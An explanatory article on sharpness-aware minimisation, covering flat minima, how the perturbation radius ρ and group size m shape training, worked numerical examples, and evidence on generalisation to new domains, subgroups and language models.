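# Sharpness-aware minimisation: how its perturbation radius works, and whether flat minima help models generalise to new domains and subgroups

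## What is a flat minimum, and what does it mean to generalise to a new domain?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal settings until its error on the training examples is low. SAM adjusts them so that the error would also stay low if the settings shifted slightly. Researchers call such settings a flat minimum, and many expect a network at a flat minimum to make fewer mistakes on new data. The user sets the size of the shift with a number called the perturbation radius, ρ (rho). Much of the research on SAM concerns how to choose ρ, and whether flatness still helps when the new data comes from a different source than the training data or when some groups of examples were rare in training.

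### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. How it does this depends on adjustable numbers called weights. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 23 million of them. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over the training examples. We can picture it as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill, towards lower loss.

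The gradient supplies the direction. It lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η (eta) scales the move:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too long, so each step uses a small random sample called a mini-batch. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual size as 32 to 512 examples. The mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. This ordinary procedure, which aims only to lower the average training loss, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is the baseline for SAM and every other method here.

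The goal of training is to generalise, which means giving right answers on examples that were absent from training. A low training loss does not guarantee this, because a large network can fit its training examples perfectly, including their accidental patterns and errors. A network is overfitting when it keeps improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. To detect this, researchers hold back some labelled examples as a validation set. They also use this set to decide when to stop training and to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as η, batch size and ρ that training does not itself adjust. They measure final performance on a separate test set.

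### Three ways to measure sharpness

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss near the minimum is a bowl, L(w) = ½aw², where a is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss). Moving the weight a distance ρ from the bottom, in either direction, raises the loss by ½aρ². With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 if a = 1 and by 0.5 if a = 100. Both bowls have the same lowest point, but the second is a hundred times sharper.

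With many weights the bowl can be steep in one direction and almost level in another, like a river valley. The Hessian is the matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss, and at a minimum its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the bowl's principal axes. The largest of them, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Three measures of sharpness follow, and the literature uses all of them under the one word:

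- **Worst-case rise**: the largest increase in loss that any move of length ρ or less can produce. For a small ρ at a minimum this is about ½ρ²λmax.
- **Average rise**: the increase in loss after a move of length ρ in a random direction, averaged over directions. This is about ½ρ² times the mean of all the eigenvalues.
- **λmax** itself, which needs no radius because it describes the curvature at a point.

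The worst-case and average measures can rank two minima in opposite orders. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and two minima of equal depth. Minimum A has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the other 999. Minimum B has curvature 1 in every direction. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so A looks a hundred times sharper. The average rise is 0.0005 for A and 0.005 for B, so A looks ten times flatter. Real networks may be closer to A than to B. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp solutions they examined climbed steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

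Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that, among equally good minima and for a very small ρ, penalising the worst-case rise in loss favours the smallest λmax, while penalising the average rise favours the smallest sum of eigenvalues. They also pointed out that SAM was designed to reduce the worst-case rise, but its mathematical guarantee for generalisation rests on the average rise. The algorithm computes neither, because it approximates the worst case with a step along the gradient. The guarantee still applies to the worst-case rise, though more loosely, because that rise is never smaller than the average.

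Convenience also influences the choice of measure. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), which studies flat minima for domain generalisation, measures the average rise in loss because sampling 100 random directions gives an unbiased estimate of it. Random sampling doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the worst case, because it can easily miss the steepest direction.

### Where the flat-minimum idea came from

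The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), and they set it out at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). At a sharp minimum, each weight must be specified to many digits because a little rounding spoils the fit. At a flat minimum a few digits are enough, so the whole network takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better, so flat minima should overfit less.

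Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into an algorithm. Around each setting of the weights they imagined a box within which the network's outputs hardly change, and they added a term to the training error that favours a large box. The box is defined by changes in outputs, not loss, so its size is related to the three measures above but differs from them. In one test, a network classified points by which side of a line they lay on, after training on 200 noisy points. The noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. Over ten paired runs, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and flat-minimum search between 0.00 and 0.25. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also report better predictions of the German stock index after training on 24 data points.

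These problems are tiny, and in the first one the new algorithm also switched off all but one of the network's hidden units. The flat solution was therefore also a smaller network, so the experiment doesn't show whether its flatness or its size helped.

Twenty years later Keskar and colleagues applied the idea to modern networks while trying to explain why networks trained on very large batches tend to perform worse on test data. They trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was 98% or more either way, but test accuracy was lower with large batches in all six cases, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss, a measure closely related to the worst-case rise. On their scale, sharpness was between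 1 and 30 for the small-batch solutions and between 205 and 925 for the large-batch ones. They attributed the difference to noise in small-batch gradients, which they argued knocks the weights out of narrow basins so that they settle only in wide ones.

This correlation is strong, but the experiment varied batch size rather than sharpness directly, and other things changed too. For example, small-batch training ends farther from its starting point, as Keskar's team noted in passing and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recalls. The difference in sharpness also doesn't match the loss of test accuracy well. The network that lost the least accuracy, 0.2 points, had a large-batch solution about 170 times sharper than its small-batch one, while another lost 3.1 points with a ratio of only about nine. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams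 and Yannakoudakis, 2025) even reports cases where the sharper solution generalises better.

### New sources and new proportions

So far "new data" has meant more data of the same kind, such as photographs set aside for testing from a shuffled pile. In use, the data often differs from what the network trained on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe data as a mixture of domains in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts of this kind. A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital or one camera. The mixture can then change in two ways.

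From here on, domain shift means that the test data comes from a domain absent from the training data, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals has to work at another. Domain generalisation is the task of performing well under this shift, usually measured by average accuracy on the unseen domain. Under subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also appears in the training data, but in different proportions. For example, a filter for toxic comments may have seen few comments that mention a particular minority and still has to judge them fairly. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The distinction between the two shifts is not always clear, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, for instance when a test domain is present in the training data but extremely rare.

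*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, an image dataset that is a standard example of domain shift. It is named after its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each contains the same seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. A network trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth, so it may have to recognise a sketched giraffe without having seen any sketches.

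Waterbirds is the standard example of subpopulation shift. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do very well by looking at the background. A ResNet-50 they trained with ERM classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% on its worst group. This failure barely lowers the average because rare groups contribute so little to it.

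According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. This affects every Waterbirds score, because correct classifications of these birds count as errors.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, and had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions on seven image datasets. The last column below gives the accuracy of plain ERM on unseen domains, averaged over the choice of held-out domain.

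| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of link between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of handwritten digits | 70,000 | 10 | 98.0 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product shots, real photos | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5 |
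| TerraIncognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from quick doodles to photos | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9 |

DomainBed hides one domain, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every domain. For each method and each hidden domain, it draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trains a network with each. It must then pick one of the 20 without using the hidden domain. The simplest rule is training-domain validation, which sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the network that does best on those images. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the hyperparameters with the best average performance on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. For comparison, DomainBed also has an "oracle" rule that uses images from the hidden domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as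 a valid way to benchmark. They ran the entire study three times with fresh random choices and trained 58,000 networks.

ERM was competitive with its thirteen rivals, averaging 66.6% over the seven datasets with training-domain validation. The best rival, CORAL, which pushes the network's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every domain, reached 67.5%. Several rivals scored below ERM, and none of the gains over it was statistically significant. The paper's main claim, that no method beat ERM by more than one point, is slightly too strong, because CORAL scored 65.0% and ERM 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out validation. Still, the advantages reported in earlier papers mostly shrank or vanished under equal conditions. For example, RSC had a published score of 87.8% on PACS but got 85.2% in DomainBed, just behind ERM. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved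 ERM by 3.7 points, far more than any special method did.

The model-selection rule also affects the scores. ERM rose from 66.6% to 68.7% under the oracle rule, so selecting on the test domain can by itself add about two points. Rules that don't use the test domain may still leak some information about it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that researchers must set the hyperparameter search range beforehand, and can do so knowing the test results. A method with an extra hyperparameter such as ρ is open to this problem.

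Later papers often drop the two MNIST datasets, which lowers ERM's average to 63.3% over the remaining five. Cha and colleagues use that figure as their baseline. It is not comparable with the 66.6% average over all seven.

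## How does SAM take one training step?

An ERM step moves the weights downhill using the gradient at their current position. A SAM step first moves the weights a short distance uphill, measures the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and applies that gradient instead of the local one. The network, the data and the learning rate can stay the same. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) derives this procedure from a formal objective using two approximations. Researchers still disagree about how much of SAM's success comes from the objective and how much from the approximations.

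### From an objective to an update

Write L(w) for the training loss at weights w, and ε for a small change to all the weights at once. ERM minimises L(w). Foret and colleagues proposed to minimise the highest loss anywhere within a distance ρ of w:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε), over every ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of ε, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum equals the loss L(w) plus the sharpness, which is the worst-case rise in loss, so it can be low only where both are low. Foret and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on ‖w‖² that ordinary training usually includes too.

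Nobody can search every direction around a network with millions of weights, so the first approximation treats the loss as a straight slope. Over a short distance the loss changes by about ε · g, where g is the gradient at w. That means multiplying each weight's change by its slope and adding up the results. Among all moves of length ρ, this sum is largest when ε points along g:

ε = ρ g / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ removes the gradient's own length, so the move always has length ρ, on steep ground or gentle.

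The second approximation concerns the gradient of L(w + ε). Since ε depends on g, and g depends on w, the chain rule produces two terms. One is the gradient of the loss at the shifted point, with ε held fixed. The other accounts for how ε itself turns as w changes, and it involves the Hessian. Software can compute this second-order term without writing out the whole Hessian, but it costs extra time, and Foret and colleagues dropped it. The full algorithm is then short:

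```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a mini-batch B
    g  = gradient of the loss on B at w
    ε  = ρ · g / ‖g‖
    g' = gradient of the loss on B at w + ε
    w  = w − η · g'
```

Both gradients come from the same mini-batch. The last line updates the original w, so the uphill move affects training only through g'. Any standard optimiser can perform this update.

### One step in numbers

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is L = ½(10x² + y²). The curvature is 10 along x and 1 along y, so the loss rises more steeply along x. The training step starts at x = 0.1, y = 1, with perturbation radius ρ = 0.05 and learning rate η = 0.1.

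The gradient is (10x, y) = (1, 1), with length √2, about 1.414. SAM therefore moves uphill by 0.05 × (1, 1) / 1.414 = (0.0354, 0.0354) and reaches (0.1354, 1.0354). The gradient there is (1.354, 1.035).

| | ERM | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient measured at | (0.1, 1) | (0.135, 1.035) |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1.354, 1.035) |
| Weights after the step | (0, 0.9) | (−0.035, 0.896) |
| Loss after the step | 0.405 | 0.408 |

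The uphill move was the same size in both directions, but it increased the steep component of the gradient by 0.354 and the shallow one by 0.035, because the curvature was ten times larger in the steep direction. More generally, the SAM gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. The added term is exactly the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so to first order in ρ, a SAM step is an ERM step on L + ρ‖g‖, the loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient.

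In this example SAM does slightly worse than ERM, because the ERM step happens to land on the valley floor at x = 0 while the SAM step overshoots to the other side. SAM has no advantage in a bowl with one minimum. Its extra push can only help where the loss has several minima, or a long valley floor whose walls are steeper in some places than others, because the push makes it harder for the weights to settle in the steep places.

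*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) gives a geometric reason for applying the SAM gradient at w, even though it is measured at another point. Seen from w, the SAM gradient points more nearly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the ordinary gradient does. In the example, the highest loss within 0.05 of the starting point lies in a direction about 36° from the x axis. The ordinary gradient points at 45° and the SAM gradient at about 37°, so a step against the SAM gradient heads almost directly away from the highest loss. Chen and Zhou proved a version of this for any loss with a bowl-shaped second-order approximation, at distances that are not too small. They saw the same pattern when they plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training, though the match was often rough and changed as training went on.

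### Does a more exact solution work better?

The approximations have little effect in the example. The uphill move raises the loss by 0.0776, and the largest possible rise within that distance is 0.0785. Restoring the dropped second-order term would change the gradient from (1.354, 1.035) to (1.410, 1.030). But that term grows with ρ²/‖g‖, so it can become important near a minimum, where ‖g‖ is small. At the minimum, g is zero and the formula for ε is undefined. Wen and colleagues showed that sharpness measured along the gradient and sharpness measured in the worst direction favour different minima, so the first approximation could in principle change which minima SAM favours.

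Foret and colleagues tested the second approximation by training a WideResNet, a ResNet with more units in each layer, with and without the second-order term. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training but diverged near the end. The network trained without the term had the lower test error, for reasons Foret and colleagues called unclear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suggest that solving the inner problem more exactly makes the same ρ too large in effect. If so, the result reflects the tuning of ρ more than the effect of the term itself.

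Results with extra uphill steps fit that suggestion. Foret and colleagues replaced the single step with up to five, keeping the total move within ρ, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 16.72% to 16.60%, a small but statistically significant gain. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps did find a maximum loss about 3% higher on each batch than one step did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared ten steps with one and found that on CIFAR-10 the best ρ halved while the test error barely changed. Chen and Zhou divided ρ among the steps and measured accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 80.93% for one step, 80.91% for two and 80.65% for four. They attribute the slight decline to the uphill path curving, which makes the last gradient a poor guide when SAM applies it back at w.

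Andriushchenko and Flammarion got only marginal gains when they moved the weights in random directions, so the direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Dividing by ‖g‖ matters little. When they left out this division and retuned ρ, test error was 4.15% on CIFAR-10, against 3.94% for standard SAM, and 19.30% on CIFAR-100, against 19.22%.

### The price of the second gradient

Computing the gradient takes most of the training time, and SAM does it twice per step. MosaicML, a training-software company, estimates in its documentation page *Sharpness Aware Minimization (SAM)* that SAM roughly halves the number of examples a processor handles per second. A fair comparison therefore gives ordinary training twice as many epochs (passes through the training set) or accounts for SAM's extra time.

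One simple way to reduce SAM's extra computation is to run it only on some steps. MosaicML used it on every tenth step, with ρ raised in proportion, which reduced training speed by about 7%. A ResNet-50 trained this way for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs, still gained 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

The other is to run SAM only late in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by switching between SAM and ERM at different points in a run. On CIFAR-100, a network that started with SAM and changed to ERM within the first 70% of the epochs ended no better than one trained with ERM throughout. A network that started with ERM and used SAM only for roughly the last tenth clearly improved, although for this they used a larger ρ than usual. They drew a path between its final weights and those of the ERM network and found that both lay in the same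 basin. So SAM could improve an almost finished network by moving it to a better part of the same basin, without having to steer it to a different one early in training.

Reducing SAM's training time is still a research topic. *Temperon* (September 2026) aims to match the quality of SAM at every step, and its subtitle gives the target as a third less wall-clock time.

### Results on familiar data

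Because SAM doubles the computation per step, Foret and colleagues let each CIFAR run without SAM train for either the normal number of epochs or twice as many, and reported the better score. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay before applying SAM, chose ρ using a tenth of the training data, and repeated every experiment five times.

With a WideResNet, 200 epochs and simple image augmentation (random flips and crops), SAM lowered the test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. With 1,800 epochs and stronger augmentation, it lowered the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.2 points or less, so chance doesn't explain these gains. The gains were smaller for networks that already had strong protection against overfitting. For example, the error of the best network tested fell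 only from 10.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet they reported each training length separately. The figures below are test error rates in per cent.

| Network | Epochs | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 20.4 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 20.9 | 18.4 |

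The main ResNet-152 result, a fall in error from 20.3% to 18.4%, compares 200 epochs of ordinary training with 400 epochs of SAM, which take four times the computation. With equal computation, SAM's error was still about a point lower, at 19.2% after 100 epochs against 20.3% after 200 ordinary epochs. For the smaller ResNet-50, the same comparison slightly favours ordinary training, with 22.3% error against 22.5% for SAM, and SAM does better only in longer runs. ResNet-152 also got worse when ordinary training went from 200 to 400 epochs, a sign of overfitting that SAM prevented. SAM seems to help most where there is most overfitting to prevent.

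Newer experiments broadly agree, but they show that the comparison depends on the baseline. In *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) trained models on CIFAR for 400 epochs with ordinary training and 200 with SAM. On CIFAR-100, SAM raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 81.55% to 83.25%, but did not improve a ResNet-18 (78.91% against 78.90%). Chen and Zhou's ResNet-18 reached 78.55% on the same dataset with ordinary training and 80.93% with SAM. However, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and reused those settings for the other methods where they could, which favours SAM. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with each method, and SAM raised its accuracy from 76.67% to 77.16%.

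Foret and colleagues reported their largest gains from SAM when some training labels were wrong. They replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and tested on clean images. With 40% of the labels affected, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy and SAM reached 93.4%. Luo and colleagues, using a different network, found a much smaller gain at that noise level, from 83.7% to 86.4%, and at 80% noise they found that SAM did worse than ordinary training, with 37.7% accuracy against 46.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with 60% noise SAM also begins to fit the wrong labels if training goes on long enough, so training still has to be stopped in time.

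SAM finds flatter minima in these settings. Foret and colleagues estimated that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (λmax) of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 was about 24 after ordinary training and about 1 after SAM. These measurements don't show whether the lower curvature causes the better accuracy.

### Why the group size m matters

The objective above defines the worst case over the whole training set, but the algorithm finds ε from one mini-batch. When training uses several processors, each usually computes its own ε from its share of the batch, and the processors average only the resulting gradients. If each share holds m examples, SAM is reducing m-sharpness, the sharpness computed separately on groups of m examples and then averaged.

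Computing ε from a small number of examples, m, is essential to SAM's benefit. In Foret and colleagues' experiments with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller values of m tended to give lower test error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared ERM, random perturbations, SAM with ε computed from the full training set, and SAM with m = 128. Only SAM with m = 128 gave a substantial improvement, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

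They then tested two explanations for why small groups help. The first was that a single uphill step comes closer to the true worst case when the group is small. This was true, and with m = 1,024 one step could miss the true maximum by as much as a factor of ten. But taking ten steps did not improve generalisation over taking one, so the accuracy of the search can't be the reason. The second was that small groups help through batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch. When they swapped it for a layer that ignores the rest of the batch, m = 4 still clearly beat m = 256.

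Luo and colleagues give a more promising account, based on gradient noise. SAM acts roughly like ERM with an added penalty of ρ‖g‖. When the examples are split into groups, the penalty becomes ρ times the average length of the group gradients. Suppose two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for the same weight. If they share a group, the gradients cancel and the penalty is zero, but if each is in its own group, both gradients have length 1 and the penalty is ρ. Small groups therefore penalise disagreement between examples that large groups would average out.

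The mathematics is cleanest for the variant of SAM that skips the division by ‖g‖. On average it minimises

L + (ρ/2)‖g‖² + (ρ/2m) tr V

where g is the gradient over the full training set and tr V is the total variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all the weights. At a minimum g vanishes, so the middle term is zero at every minimum and can't tell them apart. The last term can, and halving m doubles it. Near a minimum, for the usual classification losses, V is also approximately equal to the Hessian, so tr V is close to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A smaller m thus puts a stronger penalty on average curvature. Wen and colleagues' theory points the same way: SAM on the full training set reduces λmax, and SAM on one example at a time reduces the sum of the eigenvalues.

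Luo and colleagues measured tr V in trained networks at 572 after ordinary training and 198 after SAM. They also started networks from a deliberately poor minimum and found that a smaller m escaped it faster. These results support the mechanism but don't prove that lower variance causes the gain in accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose a different explanation, based on a simplified model called the diagonal linear network, in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. They studied problems where only a few inputs matter. Such models find solutions with fewer active inputs when training starts from smaller weights, and SAM has the same effect as shrinking the starting weights. The exponent of that shrinkage is typically about n times as large with groups of one as with the full training set of n examples. In this model SAM helps by favouring simple solutions,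 and flatness plays no direct part.

In practice, training time limits how small m can be. Once the groups are smaller than one processor's share of the batch, the processor has to handle them one after another. Luo and colleagues found that m = 64 nearly doubled the training time. Their alternative keeps the usual groups but gives more weight to examples with large gradients when computing ε. It matched the accuracy of m = 64 and took about a sixth more time than standard SAM.

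### The bound behind the method

Foret and colleagues motivated their objective with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The argument has three steps. First, the standard theorem covers a random cloud of networks rather than a single one: start from w, add Gaussian noise to every weight, and the cloud's average loss on new data is at most its average training loss plus a complexity term. Second, they assume that adding noise to w does not lower the loss on new data, so the cloud's average is an upper limit for w itself. They expect this to hold for a trained network, though not for every w. Third, they replace the cloud's average training loss with the worst loss within ρ, which is at least as high for nearly all of the cloud. The result holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

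loss on new data ≤ max L(w + ε) + √( [k log(1 + c‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/δ) + smaller terms] / (n − 1) )

Here k is the number of weights, c is a constant close to 1 for large networks, and the maximum is over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ. Raising ρ increases the first part and lowers the second, so the bound is tightest at an intermediate ρ. The bound covers new data from the same distribution as the training set, and a new domain needs a different bound.

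The theorem explains where the idea for SAM came from, but it guarantees nothing about real networks such as those in the experiments. As Foret and colleagues note in their proof, the square root in the bound exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² > ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1), which makes the bound trivially true for a loss between 0 and 1. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, including its final classification layer, so the bound is trivial once the weight vector is longer than about half of ρ. The weight vector of a trained ResNet-50 is far longer than that.

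Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that SAM's generalisation bound is loose and also ranks methods wrongly. The bound rests on the average rise in loss and covers the worst case only more loosely. By that standard, training with random perturbations or with ε from the full training set should work better than SAM with m = 128, because extending the bound to groups of 128 by taking the maximum for each group makes it looser still. In their comparison, SAM with m = 128 was the only one of the three that worked well, and the other two barely helped. They therefore call the bound an incomplete explanation, and they make a similar complaint about flatness.

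### SAM in 2025 and 2026

SAM is now a standard baseline for image classifiers, and recent improvements on it are small. Chen and Zhou's version, which searches for the worst direction once per epoch, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.04% to 77.22% with almost no extra time. On smaller tasks, it raised accuracy by up to about one percentage point.

SAM's results have been less consistent on language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2022) reported gains from using SAM in fine-tuning, where an existing model trains further on a particular task. But when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on a set of eight language tasks, SAM averaged 0.800 against 0.804 for AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models.

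During pretraining, the first and longest phase, a language model typically sees each piece of text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise examples. MosaicML found that SAM did not improve GPT-style models trained this way, and suggested that SAM may work by reducing overfitting to repeated examples. That fits the ImageNet results, where SAM helped most in long runs.

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that SAM can lower sharpness in language models mainly by changing the scale of the output scores, without improving the function the network has learned. They designed variants that avoid this and outperformed both AdamW and ordinary SAM in models with up to a billion or more weights. However, each method ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW did about half the computation.

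In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million weights with AdamW or SAM. The SAM models finished pretraining with a similar or worse loss, but they forgot less of what they had learned when fine-tuned. Fine-tuning that moves the weights by Δ raises the original loss by about ½‖Δ‖² times the curvature in the direction of Δ, so a flatter starting point should reduce forgetting. After fine-tuning on computer code to the same level of skill, the pretraining loss of a 60-million-weight model had risen by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM's slower training does not fully explain it.

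They then took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it on 50 billion more with either optimiser. The SAM version lost 31% less of its earlier performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The SAM phase increased the number of training tokens by just over 1%, so the second gradient added little computation overall. In the smaller models, a higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, without an uphill step.

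## What does the radius ρ control, and which values work?

The perturbation radius ρ sets how strongly SAM departs from ordinary training. At ρ = 0, SAM makes no uphill move and is the same as ordinary training. A larger ρ penalises steep surroundings more strongly, but if ρ is too large, the network fits its data worse. For image classifiers, the best value usually lies between 0.02 and 0.2, and 0.05 is the common default. These numbers have no absolute meaning, because two networks that compute the same function can have weights of very different sizes.

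### Too small and too large

Changing only ρ in the worked example, L = ½(10x² + y²), produces both extremes. The step again starts from a loss of 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.1. The table compares the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts with the actual rise.

| ρ | Predicted rise | Actual rise | SAM gradient | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0.405 |
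| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.014 | (1.07, 1.01) | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | (1.35, 1.04) | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.39 | (4.54, 1.35) | 1.00 |

At ρ = 0.01, a SAM step is almost the same as an ERM step but takes twice the compute. At ρ = 0.5, the rise in loss estimated from the slope is only half the actual rise, and the gradient at the perturbed point makes the weights overshoot the minimum so far that the loss nearly doubles.

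Repeating the step doesn't fix this. In the x direction, once the weight is a distance ρ from the minimum, SAM perturbs it to 2ρ, where the gradient is 20ρ, and then takes a step of 2ρ from the original position. The weight lands at distance ρ on the other side and keeps jumping back and forth, so the loss in that direction stays at 5ρ². That is 0.0125 for ρ = 0.05 but 1.25 for ρ = 0.5. A smaller learning rate η shortens the jumps, so the largest usable ρ depends partly on η.

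In *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe how too large a ρ can also draw the weights towards saddle points and local maxima. SAM in effect adds the penalty ρ‖g‖ to the loss. This penalty is zero wherever the gradient g is zero, including at those points, and it can outweigh the loss itself if ρ is too large.

A large ρ can also hurt accuracy because SAM computes each perturbation from a single mini-batch. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) reports that accuracy can fall sharply when ρ is too large, and attributes part of the drop to the effect of one batch's perturbation on all the other examples. Its method estimates the gradient over the full training set and removes that component from the perturbation. This made accuracy much less sensitive to ρ, and the advantage over standard SAM was greatest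 at large radii.

### Does a larger ρ produce a flatter minimum?

Raising ρ usually lowers λmax if the other settings stay fixed. In *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Deng and Pang (2026) trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, half of them ResNet-18s and half VGG-19s (an older image classifier), using every combination of five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. For each combination of network, batch size and learning rate, they calculated the rank correlation between ρ and λmax, which is −1 if every increase in ρ lowers λmax and 0 if there is no trend.

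All 50 correlations were negative. They ranged from −0.68 to −0.99 for ResNet-18 and from −0.30 to −0.99 for VGG-19, and only the weakest was statistically insignificant. λmax generally kept falling as ρ grew, but test accuracy could fall again once ρ became too large, so a flatter network can be less accurate on test data.

Deng and Pang also derived an upper limit on λmax at minima where SAM can stay. With the other quantities fixed, the limit is proportional to 1/ρ^(1/3), so doubling ρ lowers it by about a fifth. The proof assumes squared loss and weights already close to a perfect fit, and applies only while ρ is small enough for the local approximation to hold.

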